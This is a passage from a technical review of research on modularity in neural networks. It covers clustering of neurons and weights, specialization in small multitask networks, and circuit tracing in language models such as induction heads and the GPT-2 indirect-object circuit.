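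Hod and colleagues found almost no specialization by class. In all 20 cases, removing a random group caused more uneven damage across the classes than removing the typical cluster. The clusters therefore seem to handle features that many classes share, rather than single classes such as dogs or ships. This fits the theoretical argument that tasks with common needs tend to share parts. It also means these networks didn't show the double dissociation between classes that one would expect if each class had its own module.

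Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, combined the clustering and functional tests in one procedure and concluded that image classifiers up to ImageNet scale are "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". That seems too strong for the typical group in the 2021 results. Filan later gave a more cautious summary, that some but not all of the groups found by clustering are important and coherent. Hod and colleagues saw the method mainly as a way to screen for groups worth studying in detail. It doesn't identify the sub-task that a group performs, so it can't show whether different groups work in different ways.

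### Two meanings of "similar function"

Researchers can also group neurons by function instead of by their weights, but a neuron's function could mean either the inputs it responds to or its effect on the output. In a digit classifier, for example, two neurons might both respond to a closed loop, while one pushes the output towards 6 and the other towards 8. They have similar functions by the first definition but not by the second.

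Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether this distinction matters in practice. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Two of their measures compared what drives a pair of neurons, based on whether their activity varies together across images and whether the same small changes to the pixels affect both. Two others compared what the neurons affect, based on whether both change the network's output in the same way and whether the effect of one on the loss depends on the activity of the other. They computed each with and without an adjustment for scale, which made eight measures. For each one, they searched for the division of a layer with the highest modularity score *Q*, calculated from similarities between neurons instead of connections.

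The measures of what drives the neurons mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, and so did the measures of what the neurons affect, but the two kinds of measure agreed very little with each other. This gap was already present in untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly. A researcher could therefore correctly identify two quite different sets of modules in the same layer. What the neurons affect is probably the more relevant criterion for deciding whether a network contains parts with separate jobs, since that is what an ablation study tests.

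These networks were very small, and Lange and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether recognizing digits has a useful modular solution. They expect the mismatch to be robust, but they can't tell from their data whether it also occurs in language models.

Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead it raised *Q* more than either of the two weight penalties they tried, while the number of clusters hardly changed. *Q* rose because dropout trains groups of neurons to become near copies of one another, which makes the clusters stand out more clearly. The neurons may become copies so that if one is missing, another can supply the same information to the next layer. Lange and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may also be why dropout makes the weights more clusterable. If so, part of the strongest result in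 the 2020 paper would come from duplication within groups rather than a division of labour between them.

### Groups of neurons in language models

The studies described so far used image networks. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for functional groups in two language models, T5 and Switch Transformer. T5 is an ordinary transformer, and Switch Transformer is similar except that some of its layers are mixtures of experts. They studied only the neurons in the MLP blocks of each model's encoder, the part that reads the input.

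The study began with 576 small classification problems in three categories. In 529, the task was to tell which of two senses a word had in a sentence. In 39, it was to judge whether a statement of fact was correct. The other 8 came from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The study then measured how well each neuron's activity alone predicted the right answers to each problem, and counted the best 1% of neurons in a layer as specialized for that problem.

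If these sets of neurons were random, two of them would share about 1% of their members, as they did in untrained models. In trained models, problems in the same category shared many more neurons. Problems in different categories shared fewer, but still clearly more than chance. The neurons were therefore partly specialized by category, and some were useful for more than one.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether specialized neurons gather in particular groups. Switch Transformer's neurons are already grouped into experts. For T5, they used an existing method that divides the neurons of an MLP block into 16 groups according to correlations between them, without changing what the model computes. They called a group a "functional expert" if it contained more neurons specialized for a category than expected by chance, at a significance level of 0.001.

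In T5, 34% of the groups were functional experts for word senses, 21% for facts and 12% for tasks. A control experiment showed that the rate expected by chance, about 0.1%, is far too low a baseline. When the neurons of the trained T5 were divided into random groups, 25% of the groups still qualified for word senses, 6% for facts and 0.7% for tasks. The same neurons are often among the best for many related problems, so a random group that contains a few of them easily passes the test. Compared with random groups, the evidence is strong for tasks, good for facts and fairly weak for word senses.

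They also tested whether the groups matter causally. They divided each MLP block of T5 more finely, into 96 groups, and added random noise to the groups in the last four layers that best predicted the answers to four language tasks. Disturbing 10% of the groups in those layers, or about 3% of the groups in the whole model, lowered accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. When they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons, disturbing whole groups did more damage than disturbing the same number of high-scoring neurons selected individually, which suggests that the neurons in a group work together.

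The noise experiment doesn't show a double dissociation. Zhang and colleagues chose the groups that were useful across several tasks, and measured the damage on those tasks and on five others, all of which were language tasks. Disturbing the groups hurt both sets, so the groups are clearly important, but the experiment didn't test whether damaging the groups for one category would spare the others. Zhang and colleagues also restricted the later layers of Switch Transformer to certain experts and then fine-tuned the model. Average performance on seven tasks was 74.5 with only the functional experts, 72.8 with an equal number of other experts, and 73.2 with no restriction. These differences are small, and fine-tuning may have repaired some of the damage.

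Zhang and colleagues also followed the groups through training. The ranking of groups by how well they predicted the answers had largely stabilized after about 15% of the training steps, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. A group's score should be steadier than a single neuron's because it averages over many neurons, but the actual groups also stabilized faster than random groups of the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first sets up a coarse division and then refines what each neuron does. For T5, though, they took the groups from the finished model and applied them to its earlier versions. The result shows that the final groups already had their roles early on, but it does not rule out that another division would have looked just as stable at that point.

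### Modules whose number the researcher chooses

Zhang and colleagues had to choose the functions in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to find the functions and the groups of neurons at the same time. They recorded the activity of all MLP neurons in three open Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, while the models processed varied instructions. Their algorithm divides the neurons and texts into *K* modules, each containing some neurons and the texts on which those neurons are most active. It moves one neuron at a time to whichever module gives the highest score, then does the same with the texts, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text moves.

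The score is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module, multiplied by a measure of how balanced the module sizes are. Without the second factor, the algorithm could produce one very large module and many tiny ones.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, the modules had recognizable themes, such as programming, mathematics and writing. When Yu and colleagues raised *K* from 10 to 20, a module for algorithmic programming gave way to several narrower ones, including one for code analysis and debugging. A module for information retrieval relied on neurons in early layers, while one for mathematics and code relied on neurons in later layers. To test whether the modules carry information, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the average activity of each module. With 15 modules, the classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with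 74% when the modules came from *k*-means, a much simpler, standard clustering method. With 20 modules, the figures were 81% and 79%.

The method produces several features of the result. It assigns each neuron to exactly one module, so the modules can't overlap. Yu and colleagues chose this rule because earlier studies that started from known functions had found sets of neurons with a lot of overlap. The rule lets them identify the module a neuron mainly belongs to, but it can't show that the overlap wasn't real. The balance factor also pushes modules towards equal sizes. If all the modules were the same size, doubling *K* would divide the balance measure by four. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the measure fell by almost exactly that factor at each doubling, from 106.8 to 26.5 to 6.6 as *K* went from 5 to 10 to 20. Nothing suggests that the real functions of a language model would all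 need the same number of neurons.

The researchers also chose the value of *K*. As *K* rises, average activity within modules increases and the balance measure decreases, so neither indicates a natural number of modules. The apparent hierarchy comes from comparing separate runs, each of which had to return the requested number of modules. A language model labeled each module by summarizing the texts that activated it most. This is convenient, but a language model can probably find a common theme in most collections of similar texts. The evidence is also limited to activity. Yu and colleagues didn't report what the models could no longer do after losing a module, so it is unclear whether the modules are important to the models' abilities or only associated with them.

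The same problem affects every method in which the researcher chooses the number of groups. Spectral clustering would still return two groups if asked for two in the six-neuron graph with eight equal weights. The 2020 paper found similar results for four, seven and ten groups but different ones for two. Lange and colleagues' method determines the number of clusters automatically, but it also finds clusters in untrained networks. So the existence of groups is never a finding by itself. The groups must be compared with a null model, a version of the network or the grouping that lacks the structure in question.

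The choice of null model can reverse the conclusion. The CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were more modular than untrained networks but, on average, less modular than their shuffled copies. In T5, the groups for word senses look highly unusual compared with a simple statistical baseline but only moderately unusual compared with random groups. Lange and colleagues raise a related doubt about *Q*, whose null model comes from random graph theory. It isn't obvious how much similarity between neurons to expect by chance, so a high *Q* for similarity is harder to interpret than a high *Q* for connections.

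### Dependence on the choice of neurons as units

All of these studies assign whole neurons to groups. Superposition makes this difficult, but neurons can be the wrong units even when a network has at least as many neurons as features.

A network with two hidden neurons and no non-linear function can copy two inputs, *x* and *y*, to two outputs in more than one way. One solution sends *x* through the first neuron and *y* through the second, with weights of 1 and 0. The graph then splits into two separate halves, and the n-cut is 0. Another solution stores (*x* + *y*)/√2 in the first neuron and (*x* − *y*)/√2 in the second. The output for *x* adds the two neurons and divides by √2, and the output for *y* subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. This network computes the same function, but all eight weights have an absolute value of about 0.71. Multiplying every weight by the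 same number doesn't change an n-cut, so the lowest possible n-cut is 1, as in the six-neuron graph with equal weights.

The second network still handles *x* and *y* separately. Setting the sum of its two neurons to zero while leaving their difference unchanged would remove *x* and leave *y* intact, but removing either neuron would damage both. In a real network, the individual neurons of an MLP block are not an arbitrary choice of unit, because non-linear functions such as ReLU switch each neuron on and off separately. The information in a transformer's residual stream has no such reason to line up with individual numbers. If a network separates its tasks along combinations of neurons, clustering its individual neurons could put them all in one cluster.

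## Small networks trained on tasks chosen by the experimenter

In a clustering study, the correct groups are usually unknown. Researchers can get around this by training a small network on a task built from known sub-tasks and checking whether the network's parts match the sub-tasks. Many of these experiments use recurrent networks, in which the neurons' activity at one moment feeds back into the same neurons at the next.

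### Finding the weights that a sub-task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules made of weights instead of neurons. Two functions can pass through the same neuron and still use different weights, in which case the neuron is more like a wire than a working part. Their method starts from a trained network, freezes its weights, and learns which of them a sub-task needs:

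1. Each weight gets an adjustable number ℓ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight at 1/(1 + *e*^−ℓ). At the start, this probability is 0.9 for every weight, so ℓ is about 2.2.
2. A random draw from these probabilities gives a mask, which keeps some weights exactly as they are and sets the others to zero.
3. The masked network processes examples of the sub-task, and gradient descent adjusts the ℓ values to reduce the loss. An all-or-nothing choice has no useful slope, so the method calculates the gradient as if the mask contained smooth values between 0 and 1.
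4. A penalty proportional to the sum of the ℓ values pushes down the probability of keeping any weight that the sub-task doesn't need.
5. At the end, the mask keeps the weights with a probability above 0.5.

The mask has to be all-or-nothing because one that could rescale the weights might change the function the network performs. Even an all-or-nothing mask could create an ability instead of finding one. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, point out that masks can find subnetworks that perform well inside networks with random weights. In their experiments, masks worked much better on trained networks than on random ones. Csordás and colleagues used another safeguard, inverting the mask to remove exactly the weights it had selected. If the network can still do the sub-task, it didn't depend on those weights.

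Csordás and colleagues first asked whether different functions use different weights. They trained a feed-forward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to add or multiply two-digit numbers and return the last two digits of the result, with an extra input indicating the operation. In both networks, the two operations shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the overlap between the two sets couldn't have exceeded 1/3.8, or about 0.26, even if multiplication had used every weight that addition did. The low overlap therefore partly reflects the difference in size.

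With a mask applied, the feed-forward network tended to perform the operation the mask was trained for, whatever the extra input indicated. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers when the extra input indicated the other operation, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

### The same function learned twice

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a network uses the same weights when it has to do the same thing twice. They trained networks to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, again keeping only the last two digits, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. A network could use fewer weights by learning one adder and sending both pairs through it. The table gives the accuracy (%) on each sum after they removed weights. A random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

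| Weights that remained | Feed-forward, *a* + *b* | Feed-forward, *c* + *d* | LSTM, *a* + *b* | LSTM, *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those selected for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those selected for *a* + *b* | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Only those selected for *c* + *d* | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except those selected for *c* + *d* | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

This is a clean double dissociation, especially in the LSTM, but each network learned addition twice, once in each part. Someone who looked only at the ablation results would see two separate modules and might conclude that the network had divided its labour sensibly.

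Csordás and colleagues also trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The network could have learned a new first layer to unscramble the pixels for each task and reused the later layers, and the researchers reset the first layer for each task to make this easier. But the network again shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of unused ones. They could force it to share by starting each new mask with a high probability of keeping the weights already in use, but this requires knowing in advance which weights the tasks should share.

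Their explanation is that routing is difficult. To reuse one adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send each answer to the right place. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, so it is hard to move two inputs along different paths and have them arrive in the same format. Sharing therefore seemed to depend more on whether two tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same computation.

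### Rules or patterns

If a network doesn't reuse its parts, it may also fail to combine them in new ways. Csordás and colleagues tested this with SCAN, a task in which the network translates artificial commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes "JUMP JUMP". They trained an LSTM and a transformer on a representative mix of commands, so both could handle all the combinations. They then trained masks on a restricted set of commands, for example one that included "jump" only on its own. If a network had a general rule for "twice", one might expect the mask to keep it, so the masked network would still handle "jump twice".

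Accuracy fell substantially on the combinations missing from the restricted set. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the "jump" action. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks' solutions were not compositional, because they relied on weights for particular combinations. They found a similar drop on mathematics problems when they trained the mask on easy problems and tested it on hard ones of the same kind.

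The SCAN result is weaker evidence than the double-addition result. Csordás and colleagues argue that the restricted commands contain enough information to infer all the rules. But the penalty removes any weight that isn't needed for the restricted commands, and a network with a general rule for "twice" could still use separate weights to feed "jump" into it, which the mask would also remove. So the experiment shows that the networks didn't treat all verbs interchangeably, which fits the routing explanation, but it doesn't show that they had no general rules.

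Csordás and colleagues also trained masks for image classifiers on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at a time. Accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the others hardly changed. Without the weights for airplanes, the network often mistook airplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Hod and colleagues had found almost no specialization by class in the groups of neurons identified by clustering. The two results are compatible if each class depends on particular weights spread across neurons that many classes share.

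### Networks that learn many cognitive tasks

Neuroscientists often study simple tasks in which an animal sees a cue and has to move its eyes towards it or in the opposite direction, sometimes after a delay. Training an animal on many such tasks takes too long, but a network can learn them all. In one experiment, recurrent networks with 256 neurons learned 20 tasks, with an extra input to indicate the current one. The researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied with the stimulus during each task, and grouped neurons with similar profiles across the tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) built on this experiment.

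The groups corresponded more to processes that several tasks needed than to single tasks. One group, for example, was specialized for the tasks that require a response in the opposite direction. The clearest case involved two tasks in which the network must choose the stimulus that is stronger in one of two properties, ignoring the other property. One group of neurons was active mainly when the first property mattered, another when the second did, and a third in both cases. Removing the first group destroyed performance on the first task and left the other tasks intact, while removing the second destroyed performance on the second task, a double dissociation. Removing the third group damaged all the decision tasks.

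This happens because the input that indicates the second task has strong negative connections to the first group, which silence it, and the input that indicates the first task does the same to the second group. This resembles the invented layer of 200 neurons in the first section, where one input turned off half of the neurons in each task.

But the number of groups depended most on the activation function, which turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output and has little to do with the tasks. The researchers trained 256 networks with different settings and counted the groups in those that learned all 20 tasks. With ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, more than 80% of the networks had more than five groups. With tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, or a version of tanh without negative values, about 80% had only two groups, the smallest number the method could return.

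The tanh networks were probably just as divided, but in a way that this method misses. Driscoll and colleagues trained their own networks on 15 similar tasks. In the tanh networks, the same groups of tasks went together as in the others, but the division didn't line up with individual neurons. They argue that a network has to keep computations that could interfere with each other apart. Using different neurons is the best way to do this when neurons can only be positive and training penalizes activity, but combinations of neurons work just as well when neurons can also be negative. This is a real case of the problem with clustering neurons that the invented two-neuron network, which stored a sum and a difference, illustrated. Their explanation doesn't obviously account for the earlier result with the version of tanh without negative values, though.

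### Shared dynamics

To see what the groups of neurons compute, Driscoll and colleagues treated the activity of all the neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, which moves as the network runs. They looked for fixed points, where the activity stays the same if the inputs don't change, and studied how the activity moves around them. The network remembered a direction using a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The activity settles on the ring and stays about where it landed. The network sorted stimuli into two categories using an unstable fixed point near the boundary, from which the activity moves towards one category or the other. Driscoll and colleagues call such patterns dynamical motifs.

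Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks share a motif by changing the input that indicates the task in small steps from one setting to the other and tracking the fixed points. In a network trained to remember a direction and then respond either in that direction or in the opposite one, the same ring of fixed points was present at every step. For two tasks with less in common, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place. A jump is weaker evidence of separate motifs than a smooth path is of a shared one because, as they acknowledge, a different series of steps might have connected the two points.

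Removing groups of neurons linked the motifs to behaviour. Removing a group associated with delayed responses impaired only the tasks with delayed responses. The ring normally rotates when it is time to respond, which lets the remembered direction influence the output, but without this group it barely rotated. Groups and motifs didn't match perfectly, since disabling a single motif sometimes required removing two neighbouring groups.

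A network could also reuse motifs for a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on some of the tasks, froze all their weights, and then trained only a new input that signaled a new task, which was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. Networks that had learned just two tasks, one with opposite responses and one with memory, learned the new task about as quickly and as well as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not practiced opposite responses learned it much more slowly.

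These experiments provide more evidence about Minsky's second claim, that the parts work in different ways, than any clustering study does. The same training procedure produced two different mechanisms, a ring that stores a direction and a boundary that forces a choice. But the experimenters designed the tasks to need memory and categorization, so the result shows only that training can find different mechanisms when a task requires them.

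The reuse of motifs seems to contradict Csordás and colleagues' result that networks learn addition twice. The results might differ because all 15 of Driscoll and colleagues' tasks used the same inputs for the stimuli and the same outputs for the response, so the routing problem didn't arise. The similarity of the computations still mattered, since tasks with different requirements didn't share motifs.

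### Faces and objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues asked why the human brain has separate areas for recognizing faces. According to MIT's summary of the paper, networks trained to recognize either objects or faces did poorly on the other task. Networks trained on both tasks spontaneously developed separate systems for faces and objects. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the earlier stages of processing were more general and the final stages contained parts dedicated to faces. In the same article, Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, emphasized that nothing specific to faces had been built in.

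Networks separated the two tasks less when the second task was to recognize types of food or cars than when it was to recognize faces, according to the abstract of a talk about the work on World Wide, a site that lists scientific seminars. The human brain doesn't seem to have dedicated areas for recognizing types of food or cars. Faces probably require unusual features, because telling two people apart depends on small differences between images with the same overall layout. This would also explain why features learned for objects work poorly on faces.

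Kanwisher suggested that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like." The experiment supports the weaker claim that optimization often leads to a separate system. Other solutions may be just as good, since networks with very different degrees of modularity could all be perfectly accurate in Clune and colleagues' simulations.

Vision networks can also divide work between branches built into their architecture. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, trained networks whose convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, were all split into parallel streams. The starting weights were random, but in most of the trained networks one stream specialized in colour and another in shape. Removing the colour stream selectively impaired recognition of animate things, while removing the shape stream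 impaired recognition of both animate and inanimate things. This isn't a double dissociation, since no removal impaired recognition of inanimate things alone. Because the streams were part of the design, only their specializations emerged during training.

### What makes two modules specialize

Béna and Goodman's pairs of digit-reading modules, described earlier, can also be used to separate the effect of structure from the effects of the task and the available resources. The network must report one digit or the other depending on whether the two have the same parity, so each module needs only one bit from the other, which is whether the other's digit is odd or even.

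To measure specialization, they compared how strongly a module is linked to its own digit, *M*(own), with how strongly it is linked to the other, *M*(other):

specialization = (*M*(own) − *M*(other)) / (*M*(own) + *M*(other))

If a module's own digit can be read from its activity 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time, the measure is (90 − 30)/(90 + 30) = 0.5. However, a new output layer trained directly on the module's activity recognized digits very well even if the recurrent weights were random, because the activity still contained most of the original image. It was therefore necessary to put a layer of only five neurons in between, which can hold the digit's identity but not much of the image.

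In the 2021 experiments, the modules had 100 neurons each. Two of the three measures began to rise only when *Q* was above 0.49, meaning that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 possible connections between the modules in each direction existed. The third, based on masks, began to increase substantially at a *Q* of about 0.4.

In the later paper, Béna and Goodman varied the task, the number of neurons and connections, and the layout of the network:

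- **Task.** Specialization was weaker when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit then gives away much of the other. It was stronger when the modules received letters from two separate sets, so that learning to recognize one set was less useful for the other.
- **Resources.** Smaller modules and fewer connections between them led to more specialization. If both modules saw both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules specialized at about the point where a single module became too small to recognize both.
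- **Layout.** Separate inputs strongly encouraged specialization. A shared output layer did too, while separate outputs often led to one module making all the decisions and the other supplying it with information. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably a kind of specialization that their measures miss.

Scarce resources seem to have had the opposite effect in Csordás and colleagues' digit-recognition network, which shared more weights when it ran out of free ones. Scarcity may remove duplication, which would explain both results. When neurons are scarce, two modules that can each recognize both digits have to split the work, which increases specialization. A shortage of weights forces a network to merge separate copies of the same function, which reduces the apparent number of modules. Sharing doesn't always require scarcity, though, since Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs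 even in networks nearly ten times as large and without noise.

Specialization also changed while the network was running. When the two modules had many connections between them, specialization dropped as soon as they began to exchange information. When the digits appeared at different times, a module without a digit of its own began to specialize in the other module's digit. A researcher could therefore describe the same module very differently depending on when they measured it.

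### The influence of starting weights

Even when a task has clearly separate parts, training may not assign them to separate neurons. Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied tasks in which the right response to a stimulus depends on the context. Individual neurons specialized only when the network's activity patterns for different inputs started in a particular arrangement, or geometry. From other starting geometries, the network either did not specialize or specialized only at the level of the whole population of neurons, which they call implicit modularity.

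Networks with either the explicit or the implicit solution learned new tasks quickly and responded correctly to new stimuli, so specialized neurons were not necessary for these abilities. Modular arrangements helped the network learn new contexts related to familiar ones, while less structured arrangements were better for learning unrelated contexts.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes another case in which an obvious division in the task wasn't enough to produce specialization. Its recurrent networks had to remember information from two independent channels, but the neurons developed mixed responses to both. They divided into two specialized groups only when training included an extra penalty on information shared between the groups.

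### From small networks to large models

In most of these experiments, sub-tasks are more likely to separate when they need different computations or features, as addition and multiplication or faces and objects do. They also tend to separate when they have different inputs or outputs, but this can lead a network to learn the same thing twice. Language models partly meet both conditions. Code and prose need different knowledge, but every task uses the same input and output vocabulary and passes through the same residual stream. If Csordás and colleagues are right about routing, this sharing should make it easier for a transformer to reuse parts than it was for the network with two separate sums.

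The form of the specialization could still depend on details such as the activation function. Residual stream values can be negative, so the tanh networks may be a better guide to the residual stream than the ReLU networks.

Some features of the small experiments don't carry over to language models. In the many-task networks, an extra input indicated the current task, which made it easy to silence a group of neurons. A language model has to infer the task from the text, and a request to explain a program in French involves several at once. The order of training also matters. The networks learned the 20 tasks mixed together, much as pretraining mixes different kinds of text. When the researchers taught tasks one after another and protected the weights important for earlier ones, many more neurons took part in both of the tasks with competing properties. Fine-tuning likewise follows earlier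 training, so it may produce less separation than pretraining does.

The main limitation is that the experimenters knew what the sub-tasks were. A network trained on 15 tasks made of memory, categorization and delayed responses has a limited number of sensible ways to divide. Nobody has a comparable list of sub-tasks for the text of the internet, and a language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons could divide in ways that no one has thought to test. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their set-up may be too simple for some kinds of specialization to appear. The small experiments are therefore better for showing what gradient descent can do, and for exposing misleading measurements, than for predicting how much specialization a large model will have.

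## Circuits traced one mechanism at a time

Researchers can study a language model without a list of its sub-tasks by choosing one behaviour and working backwards from the model's output to the units that produce it. These units form a circuit, a small connected set that causes the behaviour. Tracing a circuit can show how a part works as well as where it is, so it can help answer Minsky's question of whether the parts work in different ways.

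### Swapping activity between two runs

The basic method, activation patching, uses two inputs that differ in one detail and have different right answers:

1. The researcher runs the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and stores the output of every unit.
2. The researcher runs it on the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John".
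3. The researcher repeats the second run, but replaces the output of one attention head with the output that head had in the first run.
4. If the model now favours "Mary", the head carries information that helps to decide between the names.

Both sentences are about the same two people in the same store, so the swap doesn't change the grammar or the topic. Deleting the head would also remove the information it carries about grammar and topic.

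A patched head can influence the answer directly or through later heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching to separate these effects. The method sends the head's changed output to only one chosen destination, while the other heads keep their original activity. They first looked for heads that directly affect the model's output, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input.

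Researchers then test whether a proposed circuit is necessary by removing it and checking whether the behaviour fails, ideally comparing the result with the removal of the same number of other units. They test whether it is sufficient by removing everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives. To remove a unit, they usually replace its activity with its average over similar inputs, because later units may depend on that average and setting it to zero can disrupt them. If a network has two copies of a mechanism, a circuit containing only one of them can pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test, because the other copy can still produce the behaviour.

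### Induction heads

The best-known circuit continues repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later contains "Ms" again, and treat each word as one token. The head in the earlier layer has added the information that the previous token was "Ms" to the position of "Okafor". At the second "Ms", the head in the later layer, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to "Okafor" and raises the probability that it comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the model isn't just recalling a phrase from its training data.

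Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers throughout training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and fairly suddenly, at the same time as the models became much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, so something else that formed at the same time could have been responsible.

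*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests more directly whether larger models need induction heads, using artificial sequences of tokens whose patterns the models had to learn. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is strong evidence for sequences of this kind, which suit induction heads well, but Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis was broader, that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

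The timing of induction heads also seems to follow a rule. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a modified transformer on a simplified task and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with the name of the person who receives the object. Twenty-six heads do most of the work. In the order in which information passes through them, the main types are:

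1. **Previous token heads** mark the position after the first "John" with the information that "John" came just before it.
2. **Duplicate token heads** and **induction heads** act at the second "John". They find the earlier one and record its position.
3. **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last word, "to". They read the record at the second "John" and reduce the attention that later heads pay to that name.
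4. **Name mover heads**, also at the last word, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues think this may limit the loss when the model is wrong. The remaining eight are backup name mover heads, which normally do little copying of names.

The researchers measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. When they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with averages, the difference was still about 3.10, or 87% of the original.

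If the circuit finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 0.7% of cases with the original prompts, and in 23% when an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" repeated the right name. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

It was harder to show that the name mover heads were necessary. When Wang and colleagues removed all of them at once, the difference between the names' scores fell by only 5%, because the backup heads began to copy the name. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned this redundancy from dropout, much as Lange and colleagues suggested for duplicated neurons in image networks.

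The researchers also compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The two behaved similarly when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole type. But an automatic search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap as large as 3.09, nearly the size of the original difference. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the 26 heads don't include. The study also left the MLP blocks unexplained, although removing all of them after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

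### Several algorithms for one sum

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a network learns one method or many, because people already know several ways to do it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Clocks do the same with 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Many of the networks represented each number as a point on a circle, but used the points in different ways. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, and their sum, 420°, is the same angle as 60°, the position of 2. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, this point lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. The halfway points of all pairs that add up to 2 on the clock lie on the same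 line through the centre, so the line gives the answer.

The score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer *c* is

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer. But the extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero when *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the halfway points of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both exactly at the centre, although the sums differ.

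A network can correct for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. One Pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with all six. In this case, the apparently separate parts are largely one mechanism repeated with different settings, which Minsky would not have counted as a society.

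The choice of algorithm depended on the architecture. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. As the researchers increased the role of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. These two algorithms do not explain most of the networks. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks met the researchers' strict criterion for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers.

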